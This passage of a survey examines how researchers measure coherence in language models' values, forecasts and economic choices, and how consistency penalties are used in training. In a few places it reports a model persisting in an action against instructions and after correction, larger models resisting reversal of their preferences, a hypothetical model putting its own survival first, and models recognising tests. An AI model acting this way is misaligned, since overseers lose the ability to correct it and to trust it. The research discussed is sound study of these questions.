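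The third test extends the one that Regenwetter and colleagues proposed for people whose tastes drift. It allows a model to represent several reasonable moral views, as long as each is consistent.

The models' choices clearly had some structure, although Wasson and colleagues emphasise the failures. The choices followed a ranking 36 times out of 60, far more often than expected by chance. If we ignore ties, only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of choice over 21 pairs (0.24%) follow a ranking. The more serious problem is that the structure often depended on which violation came first. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven, but ranked it second from last when the order was reversed.

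### How averaging can create a ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. Four of the five models passed both the loose single-ranking test and the mixture test on these averages. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people had in an earlier study. Yet Gemini had failed the mixture test on every individual set.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model chooses among X, Y and Z in two different settings.

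| | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First setting | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Second setting | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the first setting, the model usually prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. In the second, it usually has the opposite preferences. The averages nevertheless look like a mild preference for X, then Y, then Z, an ordering the model didn't show in either setting. Averaging can also make coherent preferences look incoherent, as with the person in the first section whose tastes changed from day to day.

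If several sets of probabilities pass the mixture test, however, their average must pass too. Each set could come from a mixture of rankings, so the average could come from combining those mixtures. Even when the sets fail, their average can pass.

The paper reports that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets, which is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok but not of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave for the fourth set, in both orders. It was also the most consistent model overall, so its average may reflect something real. We still can't be sure that the ranking is about moral principles, because human raters judged the physical care violations more serious than the loyalty violations in every set. A model could therefore produce the same ranking by responding to severity.

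*Utility Engineering* also averaged answers across both orders of the options before looking for cycles. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. The researchers counted this as a 50–50 preference and interpreted it as the model's way of expressing indifference. In support, they found that GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. They also found that averaging made the utilities fit much better.

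The car example is fairly convincing, but the better fit is not. The formula for utilities doesn't include the order of the options, so removing the effect of order would improve the fit whether the model was indifferent or biased towards the letter A. Averaging makes sense if we want to know what a model prefers apart from the order. But someone who asks for advice usually asks only once, and the answer they get depends on the order of the options.

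### What forced choice leaves out

Forced choice creates another problem, because a model with no preference between two outcomes still has to pick one. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested this on GPT-4o's apparent ranking of human lives by nationality. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries when a five-point scale included that option.

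This doesn't prove that the original ranking was meaningless. Developers train models to answer such questions even-handedly, so GPT-4o might choose a neutral answer when offered one and still favour some countries when forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly. But a tendency that disappears when the model may decline to choose is poor evidence of a deeply held value, especially after a logarithm has converted it into an exchange rate of ten to one.

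A model's choices can also depend on the task it is doing when asked. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings of 50 outcomes were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was about 2.5 times as high in one context as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions, but with no context it did so for none.

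These results fit the idea of a coarse ranking. Models reliably prefer saving lives to receiving money, and receiving money to owing it, but their finer trade-offs depend on how someone asks. The most alarming claims in *Utility Engineering* are about those finer trade-offs.

Even a stable ranking may have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, presented as competitions in which the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models that it was important to do well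 produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to improve their work and the judges were able to recognise the improvement.

This result weakens the inference from coherent choices to a goal that the model will make an effort to achieve. It doesn't show that the models' preferences were unreal, because people can also prefer one charity to another and work equally hard for both. The open-ended questions in *Utility Engineering* don't test whether a model will make an effort, because naming a painting is only a choice.

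### Whether coherence makes a model trustworthy

Mazeika and colleagues claim that language models have coherent values. Ajayi and colleagues doubt this, but argue that models *should* have them. A reversal on a ladder shows that a utility function describes a model imperfectly, but it is a fault in the model only if coherence is a standard the model should meet. Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their test as a training reward to remove such faults.

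Coherent values matter for trust because developers cannot test every situation in advance, so they need to predict a model's behaviour elsewhere from its behaviour in tests. Suppose an assistant always asks for permission before spending £100 of your money. You can conclude that it will also ask before spending £1,000 if its choices reflect a stable concern for your consent, but not if they change unpredictably with the amount or the wording.

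Current models often fall short of coherence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) placed nine models in three simulated jobs, such as monitoring a chemical leak, and had each model decide whether to take a particular action. Rewording the situation without changing any relevant fact shifted a model's rate of acting by as much as 99 percentage points.

Libert and colleagues also found that firm preferences can cause trouble. In a dilemma set at a financial company, Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently told customers about the company's data policies, although its instructions discouraged this. It sometimes kept doing so after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. GPT-5.4 was much less consistent in the original dilemma but always did the right thing once everyone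 agreed on what that was. Libert and colleagues therefore describe coherence as a "floor" that a model has to reach before we can align it with any particular values. They warn that training directly for their measures might produce rigid rule-following, and recommend using the measures only for evaluation until someone has checked whether it does.

A coherent model can also have bad values. If a model consistently put its own survival above people's, it could pursue that goal across many situations, whereas a model that did so only under certain wordings would often undo its own work. Coherence would make the bad value easier to detect because it would show up in many tests, as long as the model behaved the same way outside them. But detecting the value helps only if developers can still change it, and the finding that larger models are more averse to having their preferences reversed is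 some reason for concern.

People disagree about which values would be bad on some questions. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) compared GPT-5.1's preferences about teaching with the views of 23 experts. The model's choices were transitive in 99.78% of the triples tested. This consistency was easier to achieve because the 144 scenarios included both good and bad examples of the same teaching principles, which are easy to rank. But GPT-5.1 also took consistent positions where the experts disagreed. For instance, it favoured responding to learners' emotions, whereas only 5.9% of the experts in the final round thought AI should simply provide emotional support itself. Most either wanted it to refer learners to a person or thought the right approach depended on the context.

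Greater coherence would make GPT-5.1's position on emotional support easier to predict, but it would not give a school more reason to accept that position. A school that disagreed would need to be able to change the model's behaviour, and the case of Claude and the data policies shows that a very consistent model can still fail to change its behaviour when it should.

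## Scoring language models for coherent forecasts and rational choices

Researchers have scored language models' forecasts by checking whether the probabilities are consistent with each other, which can be done without waiting, sometimes for years, to learn the outcomes. For example, if a model says that rain is 60% likely and no rain is 50% likely, at least one number is wrong, because the two should add up to 100%. Researchers have built similar scores for models' choices, since there is no set of correct answers to check a model's values against.

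### The largest guaranteed profit

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models to forecast stock returns. Each model saw a stock's returns for the previous 60 trading days, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, but not the stock's name. It then gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in a particular range. The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. The researchers asked about each event in a separate conversation, because different users' questions normally reach a model that way.

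In one of the less coherent sets of answers, a return between −1 and 0 had a probability of 0.4000, a return between 0 and 1 had 0.3833, and a return between −1 and 1 had 0.8167. The probabilities of the two parts add up to only 0.7833, so someone could profit by betting on each part and against the whole, with each bet paying 1 unit.

| Return | Bet on −1 to 0 | Bet on 0 to 1 | Bet against −1 to 1 | Total |
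|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | +0.6000 | −0.3833 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.4000 | +0.6167 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| Anything else | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | +0.0334 |

Larger bets would earn more without making the forecasts any less coherent, so Andrews and Sarkar divide the profit by the total stake. Here the total stake is 3 units, so the profit is 0.0111 per unit staked.

With 14 events it is hard to spot the best combination of bets, so they find it with a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For event number i, pᵢ is the model's probability and bᵢ is the stake, which is negative for a bet against the event. Mᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The programme chooses the stakes that

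maximise the lowest value, over all possible outcomes, of b₁(M₁ − p₁) + b₂(M₂ − p₂) + … + b₁₄(M₁₄ − p₁₄)

subject to |b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₁₄| ≤ 1

The result is 0 exactly when the probabilities are coherent. It can also be defined without betting, as the smallest amount for which changing each probability by at most that amount can make the whole set coherent. In the example, raising each part by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 makes both sides equal to about 0.806.

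### Fifteen models

The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, a publicly downloadable model that OpenAI released in August 2025. A bettor could make an average of 0.0021 per unit staked against it, and almost a hundred times as much, 0.1994, against the least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2. A forecaster who answered 50% to every question would lose 0.25, because the bettor could stake a quarter of a unit against each of the four ranges, collecting 0.50 in total and paying out 0.25.

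The models' Brier scores differed much less, ranging from 0.1966 to 0.2157, partly because daily stock returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew the exact frequency of every event would still average about 0.205, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25. More predictable events would probably have separated good forecasters from bad more clearly.

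More coherent models tended to be more accurate. The rankings by coherence and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. The coherence scores also separated the models better. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy.

The accuracy figures should be read with some caution, because several of the models may have learned from text written after the forecast dates, which ran from August to December 2025. A model that had memorised the outcomes would get a better Brier score, and its forecasts would also be perfectly coherent. The researchers also used each provider's default reasoning settings, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each model reasoned before answering.

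### A cup of coffee and a hunch

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to study what makes forecasts less coherent. In one experiment, they added one of seven irrelevant notes from the person asking. Most of the notes, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way," made the forecasts significantly less coherent. The worst increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. In two of the most damaging, the person either mentioned feeling optimistic or admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a hunch that the probability was around 70%.

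The hunch could do this by pulling the model's probabilities for an event and its opposite towards the same number. Suppose the model would otherwise give them 30% and 70%. If the hunch moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%, the first rises to 34% and the second stays at 70%. They now add up to 104%, and a bettor can make 0.02 per unit staked.

Relevant information didn't always help either. The model's forecasts became more coherent when it was told how often past returns had fallen in each range. But telling it to count those returns and start from the proportions made its forecasts much less coherent, as did adding the company's name and a news headline.

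The model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the researchers' questions, so its errors were not mainly random. But when they asked about all 14 events in one question, the incoherence almost disappeared, and what remained was about the size of the rounding error. The model could evidently forecast coherently when it saw all the events together.

People can show a similar pattern. Savage made his choices consistent after listing the lottery tickets in a table, and Tversky and Kahneman's participants always chose the better pair of gambles when they saw the pairs already combined. We could say that they understood the principle but hadn't noticed that it applied. Saying the same of GPT-OSS-120B is kinder than saying it has no consistent view of the stock market, but someone who asks it a single question still gets the less coherent kind of answer.

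Questions about combinations of events were harder. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets that had the same number of events but differed in how closely the events were connected. For example, one set might include the chance that stock A ends up in a certain range, and the chances that it does so while stock B ends up in each of the four ranges. The last four probabilities should add up to the first. Sets with this extra connection had a guaranteed profit about 0.001 higher for two stocks, and 0.002 higher for one stock over two days.

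### Ten checks for forecasters

An earlier benchmark tested a wider range of subjects but looked at only a few related questions at a time. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took questions from prediction websites and news articles, then used a language model to write logically related ones. They defined ten checks and scored models from 2024 on each. This table shows four of the checks. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores.

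| Check | Rule | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini's failures, website questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |

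A set of answers failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check more than half the time.

The conditional check predicted accuracy best, perhaps because passing it requires some understanding of how events affect one another. The combined score from all ten checks correlated with the Brier scores at 0.62 for the website questions and 0.49 for the news questions. But error rates on a general knowledge test correlated almost as well, at 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the correlation may therefore arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge.

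Paleka and colleagues' measure also uses guaranteed profit, but under betting rules that penalise mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily. For example, one forecaster might give an event and its opposite 50% and 60%, while another gives them 89% and 1%. Both pairs miss 100% by 10 points, and Andrews and Sarkar's programme scores both at 0.05. Paleka and colleagues' formula gives about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The higher score for the second pair seems right for rare events, since giving the event 89% implies an 11% chance of its opposite, which the forecaster put at 1%.

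Selected checks are easier to pass by accident. A forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly, but would do very badly on the 14 stock-market events. Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that avoiding this is the advantage of building a test on a representation theorem. If a model's probabilities pass de Finetti's test, some probability distribution fits all of them, so no other coherence test of the same answers could find a fault. Asking about more events could still reveal one.

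Paleka and colleagues also tried repairing inconsistent forecasts. Their program asked GPT-4o mini a question and some related ones, found the nearest consistent set of answers, and reported the answer from that set to the original question. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or consistency on other checks.

That is consistent with De Bona and Staffel's theorem, which guarantees that moving towards the nearest coherent beliefs improves the accuracy of the whole set of beliefs. The program reported only one of them, and the accuracy of a single belief can get worse. Suppose the program changes 50% for A and 60% for not-A to 45% and 55%. The total Brier score for the pair is certain to improve, but if A is true, the score for A alone worsens from 0.25 to about 0.30.

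A score that doesn't need outcomes is most useful for questions about the distant future. Paleka and colleagues wrote 3,000 checks for events that will be settled by 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. They found guaranteed profits of 0.007 to 0.008, more than three times those for the next day's return.

### Two trips to the shop

Economists test choices in a similar way, by looking for contradictions in what someone buys. Suppose a shopper spends $20 on fruit on each of two trips.

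| | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Bought | Cost of the other trip's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | $1 | $2 | 4 apples, 8 oranges | $13 |
| Second trip | $2 | $1 | 9 apples, 2 oranges | $16 |

On the first trip, the shopper could have bought the second basket and had $7 left for more fruit, so they seem to prefer the first basket. On the second trip, they could have bought the first basket with $4 to spare, which suggests they prefer the second. If the shopper always likes having more fruit, no fixed utility function can explain both purchases.

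The rule they broke is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If someone buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B, we infer that they like A at least as much as B. We can chain these inferences, from A to B to C. Under GARP, if the chain ranks A at least as high as C, the person must never buy C when A would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy this rule if and only if they maximise some utility function that always favours having more.

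Most people break GARP occasionally, so economists also measure how badly they break it. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index does this by ignoring comparisons where the other basket would have saved only a little money. On the shopper's second trip, the first basket would have cost $16, or 80% of what they spent. If we count only baskets that cost less than 80% of the money spent, we ignore that comparison and the contradiction disappears. The shopper's index is therefore 0.80, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent shopper.

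The index can be 1 even when the choices conflict. This would happen if the first basket had cost exactly $20 on the second trip, because ignoring even the smallest saving would remove the conflict. Andrews shows that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 this kind of test. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers gave people the same tasks. These are the average values of the index.

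| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, eleven fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for itself or a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in the standard format. But its scores fell sharply when the task gave prices in points per unit instead of units per point, even though the available choices were the same. Its scores also fell when it had to choose from eleven possible divisions of the points. Both changes affected people less.

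Only some later models have scored higher than GPT-3.5 in the standard format. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports average scores on risky assets of 1.000 for GPT and DeepSeek models, 0.980 for Qwen and 0.953 for Llama. A test with two goods and 25 budgets may now be too easy to distinguish the best models. A shopper who spent 50 points on each good, whatever the prices, would get a perfect score, because that maximises the product of the two quantities. Chen and colleagues' estimates imply that GPT-3.5 instead shifted its spending towards the cheaper good.

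A test of consistency also has to specify whose choices should be consistent. Rawat points out that the theory assumes a single agent facing explicit budgets, whereas a language model faces prompts. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each set of questions, since a pensioner and a student have no reason to spend money the same way. But within a role, the model should give the same answer however a question is worded, so Andrews would count GPT-3.5's reaction to the reworded prices as a failure.

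### Testing the four axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* also tested directly whether language models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, using small sets of questions about money and morals. It found that models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering.

To test completeness, the researchers presented the same two options in both orders. A model failed if it changed its choice or said the options were incomparable. To test continuity, they offered a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. They raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. To pass, a model had to switch from the $20 to the gamble once and not switch back.

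One question on independence was a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The prompt included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. The first option is obviously better, so someone who made the Allais choices would also pass this question. Because the question has an explicit goal and a correct answer, it tests whether a model can follow instructions more than whether its own preferences satisfy independence.

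In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by the average and standard deviation of their returns, without specifying a goal. The models had to answer in one word, with no reasoning first. They ranked the investments almost perfectly consistently and almost never chose one that was worse in both respects. They did worse on two other tests. Moving an investment to a different place in the list, or adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the others, could change how much a model favoured an investment.

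These effects usually changed the strength of a preference without reversing it, so they altered the choice only when two investments were nearly equal. This is consistent with the coarse rankings in the earlier tests of models' values.

Comparing these benchmarks by the names of their axioms is risky because the same name can refer to different measures. Buchanan and Foster measured completeness by the probability that the model answered with one of the listed labels, such as "A" or "B". A model that chose "A" whatever the options were would have perfectly complete preferences by that measure, but it would fail every completeness question in *Sparks of Rationality*.

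### When the odds are unknown

*Sparks of Rationality* also asked models to bet on drawing a red ball from one of two urns. The first contained 25 red balls and 25 black ones, and the second contained 50 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. Drawing a red ball from either urn paid $30, and most of the models nearly always chose the first urn.

The preference for known odds over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion, and the economist Daniel Ellsberg made it famous in 1961. Choosing the first urn doesn't break any axiom by itself, because the model might assign red a lower probability in the second. To find a violation, we also have to ask which urn it would choose if black paid the $30. A person or model that strictly prefers the first urn for both bets would have to give red and black each less than a 50% chance in the second urn, although one of them is certain to come up. No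 coherent probabilities can explain both choices in Savage's theory.

Other theories allow it, including one that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. Their agent considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the probability least favourable to it. If the chance of red in the second urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a $30 bet on either colour is worth 0.4 × $30 = $12, compared with $15 for the first urn.

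This agent doesn't have to lose money to a bookmaker. It would pay at most 0.40 for a bet that returns 1 unit on red, and would want at least 0.60 to sell one. If it bought a bet on each colour, it would pay at most 0.80 in total and be certain to get back 1. Andrews and Sarkar's programme doesn't allow for such an agent, because it requires one probability per event and assumes that the model would both buy and sell at that price.

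The axioms the researchers choose determine whether ambiguity aversion lowers a model's score. Andrews notes that some people might want ambiguity aversion in a system facing real uncertainty. But a medical adviser that always preferred known odds would never suggest a new treatment over an equally promising old one, even if trying the new one would reveal how well it worked.

Researchers could report how well a language model's choices fit several theories instead of picking one theory in advance. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) does this for people, testing their investment choices against Savage's theory and against theories that permit ambiguity aversion. Participants can avoid the unknown odds by investing so that their payoff is the same in each of the uncertain states.

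### Perfect scores and bad decisions

The earlier forecaster who expected rain every day in a dry place would get a perfect coherence score. So would Andrews and Sarkar's example of a forecaster who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. In their next-day test, this forecaster would give a probability of 1 to every event that includes the top range and 0 to the others, so nobody could make a guaranteed profit by betting against these probabilities. If returns followed a bell curve, its Brier score would average about 0.48, more than twice as bad as that of the least accurate model they tested.

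None of the 15 models behaved like this, so coherence and accuracy were correlated among them. But the correlation might not hold if developers used the score as a training penalty.

Choices can be consistent with one another and still be bad. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts, chosen so that each model could complete about half of them. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. A model that accepted every contract would roughly break even on average, while one that accepted only those it could complete would earn about 50 cents per contract offered.

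Every model overestimated its chances of success. Suppose a model gains $1 if it succeeds at a task and loses $1 if it fails. If it believes it has an 80% chance of success, it expects an average gain of 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60, so it accepts the task. If its true chance is 50%, its average gain is zero. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility given their own probabilities, so the problem was the probability estimates.

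GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after seeing its earlier failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and started to make money, although its stated chances of success fell much less. Its caution partly made up for its overconfidence. A benchmark that scored only whether its choices fitted its beliefs would not have measured this improvement.

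### Simulating a person and advising one

Companies and researchers also use language models to stand in for people, for instance to predict how customers will react to a price. A good stand-in has to reproduce people's mistakes, so GPT-3.5's near-perfect consistency on the budget tests would be a fault in a simulated shopper, though a virtue in an adviser. Its preferences also varied much less between runs than people's do between individuals. Similarly, Llama's 0.953 on risky assets makes it a more lifelike investor than the models that scored 1.000, because average scores in studies of people range from 0.881 to 0.980.

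Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, mention both uses but generally give higher scores for less bias. Their benchmark also includes a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, though both do badly if both betray. They measure rationality in this game by how often the model betrays its partner. Many people cooperate even in a single round, so a model that imitated them well would score lower, and some users would prefer an adviser that cooperates.

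*Sparks of Rationality* makes the distinction explicit, and one of its results would be a failure whether a model is meant to imitate people or to choose rationally. People usually want more money to sell a mug they own than they would pay to buy the same mug. The models instead gave lower selling prices than buying prices, which leaves them open to exploitation. If a model would pay $10 for a mug and sell it for $8, a trader can sell it the mug, buy it back, and keep $2. A trader can't exploit the human bias this way, because someone who would pay at most $8 and accept no less than $10 would refuse both trades.

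An adviser that passes all these tests may still follow its own preferences instead of its client's. All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models were cautious about risk when not told how cautious to be, but how cautious they were differed between companies. Two assistants with consistent preferences could therefore recommend different investments to the same client, who might have wanted to take more risk than either recommended.

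## Training language models to be consistent

Developers can use coherence scores to train models as well as to test them. Most training scores one answer at a time, whether the model is learning to predict the next word or to earn rewards for its answers. Such training doesn't compare the model's answers to related questions, so those answers can conflict even if the training works perfectly.

### Two authors who disagree

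Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves this with a simple example. Suppose two people each wrote half of a model's training text. The first always says that mountain A is higher than mountain B, and the second always denies it. The first wrote 70% of the formal text, and the second wrote 70% of the casual text.

A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a 70% chance when asked about it formally and a 30% chance when asked casually. A bettor could buy a bet on the claim for 0.30, sell the same bet back for 0.70, and keep 0.40 whichever mountain is higher. Training on more text from the same authors would not remove the inconsistency, because the model already predicts their text perfectly.

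A user's style is evidence about who is writing, so you could object that the model has done nothing irrational. Dragonevskiy accepts the premise, but replies that style is no evidence about the height of mountains. The model can't learn this from prediction alone, because the training objective doesn't specify which questions mean the same thing.

Dragonevskiy concludes that only a training term that compares answers can close the gap. That seems too strong, since a developer who knew which mountain was higher could teach the model the right answer in both styles. But nobody can do this for every claim, and in the experiments below, teaching a model some facts this way did not make its answers about other facts agree.

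### A general objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose adding such a term to ordinary training. In its simplest form, training would maximise

performance on the task + λ × average consistency

The consistency of a set of answers is 0 if they fit together and −1 if they conflict, and λ sets the weight of consistency in the training objective. Training for consistency could help reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Developers could ask the model each maths question twice, once with a wrong answer suggested by the user and once without. If the two answers conflict 30% of the time and λ is 0.5, the objective falls by 0.15. The model can avoid this loss by giving the same answer both times, even if that answer is wrong.

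To stay consistent, a model that learns a new fact should change any answers that contradict it. Pres and colleagues would also apply the objective to models' descriptions of themselves, so that a model's stated accuracy on maths questions, such as 70%, matches its actual accuracy.

Somebody still has to specify which answers conflict. Pres and colleagues think this is easier than writing the right answers, since a language model can often judge whether two answers are compatible. They also expect some models to avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to be useful, which is one reason to keep the term for ordinary performance in the training objective. Too much pressure for consistency could make a model rigid in tasks where it should respond to context.

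They discuss a more speculative safety worry. A model under strong pressure to behave consistently everywhere might develop a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when people are testing it. They don't find this decisive, because a model that described its own behaviour accurately should be easier to oversee. They propose correcting particular inconsistencies rather than making models perfectly consistent.

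### Which inconsistencies to penalise

Andrews suggests taking the consistency conditions from a representation theorem. A penalty based on such a theorem covers everything that a given standard of rationality requires of the answers tested, whereas a developer who penalises only a handful of conflicts may miss others. The developer also doesn't have to decide in advance what the model's probabilities or utilities should be.

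Two of the proposed penalties come from tests described in the previous section: the largest guaranteed betting profit, and 1 minus Afriat's index for choices between goods. A third, based on a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, tests whether a model combines its beliefs and preferences properly. Suppose a model buys some tickets that pay $10 if tomorrow is rainy and others that pay $10 if it is dry.

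| | Price, rain ticket | Price, dry ticket | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase, $5 to spend | $2 | $1 | 2 rain, 1 dry |
| Second purchase, $21 to spend | $1 | $1 | 10 rain, 11 dry |

For someone who doesn't enjoy risk, buying more rain tickets than dry-weather tickets at twice the price makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. The second purchase makes sense only if dry weather is at least as likely as rain, so no single set of beliefs fits both. The purchases still pass Afriat's test, because the second set of tickets would have cost $31 at the first prices, far more than the model had. The new penalty is only 1 − 10/11, or about 0.09, because the conflict would disappear if we ignored the slight difference between 10 and 11 tickets. When Andrews wrote, apparently nobody had run this test on a language model.

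All three penalties can fall gradually as a model's answers improve, which is useful in training. Some alternatives change only in steps. One published measure of departures from expected utility, for example, depends only on the order of the payoffs by size, so it stays the same until two of them swap places. Andrews also suggests having a second model look for new problems that expose inconsistencies.

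Andrews says that a model could reduce these penalties to zero and still have terrible beliefs and goals, so developers would need other training signals. They would also have to decide which standard of rationality to impose, since the strictest rules out ambiguity aversion. The Echenique–Saito test covers only choices about money.

### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy tried a betting penalty in September 2026. The first step was to check whether four small models were incoherent enough to make training worthwhile. They were not, by a rule set in advance, because the typical guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model. But the models did much worse on two kinds of question. They often gave a claim and its negation probabilities that didn't add up to 1, and they often gave the same claim different probabilities when asked in Russian and in English.

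The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities. But a bettor could make a median guaranteed profit against it of 0.43 per unit staked on the heights of mountains, and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers. The maximum is 0.5, which the bettor could make if the model was certain that a claim was true in one language and certain that it was false in the other.

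The training experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One version was trained to give true answers to factual questions. The other had the same training plus a penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could make by betting on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in both languages. For example, a model that assigned a probability of 0.9 to a claim and 0.4 to its negation would receive a penalty of (0.9 + 0.4 − 1)/2 = 0.15. These are the averages over four runs, tested on new questions.

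| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and betting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Profit from the two languages (mean) | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Correct on facts | 55% | 86% | 79% |
| Correct on chains of comparisons | 72% | 95% | 70% |

Teaching only facts made the model much more accurate but less coherent about negations, which fits the argument that training on single answers does not remove conflicts. The betting penalty almost eliminated those conflicts, but on average it made the model less accurate than teaching facts alone did.

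The four runs behind the average had very different results. In the best run, the model had a median negation profit of 0.006 and got 86% of the facts and 98% of the chains right. In two others, its answers stopped tracking the truth, and it did no better than guessing on questions such as whether A is taller than C when A is taller than B and B is taller than C.

Dragonevskiy found that models had collapsed in two ways. In one, the model gave every claim a credence of 0.5. In the other, it had extreme credences that agreed with one another but no longer had much to do with the truth. For example, it might be certain in both languages that the shorter of two rivers was longer, and equally certain that the negation was false. The penalty is zero in both cases because a bettor can't make a guaranteed profit. The training rewarded true answers to the factual questions, but it didn't score the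 model's credences in the bet claims for accuracy.

### Adding a Brier term

The obvious correction is to penalise inaccurate credences too. Dragonevskiy added a penalty of half the squared difference between the model's credence and the truth, for every claim in the bets whose truth value was known. The penalty is 0.125 for a credence of 0.5 in such a claim, and 0.5 for certainty in a falsehood. It did not apply to claims about fictional people and places, because 0.5 is a reasonable credence when there is no fact to know.

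Over ten runs, the median profit from negations averaged 0.0015. The models got 85% of the facts and 91% of the chains right, compared with 83% and 94% for models taught only facts. Eight runs met the stability standard set in advance. Of the other two, one had clearly deteriorated and the other scored 84% on the chains, below the required 85%.

In the repeat, Dragonevskiy also reduced the weight of the betting penalty from 1 to 0.3, and saved the model regularly during each run to keep the version that did best on separate questions. Four further runs with a weight of 1 did well, so the lower weight was probably not essential. The experiments don't show how much of the improvement in stability came from the Brier term and how much from picking the best version.

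They do show what the two penalties did to coherence, because Dragonevskiy also trained models with the Brier term and no betting penalty.

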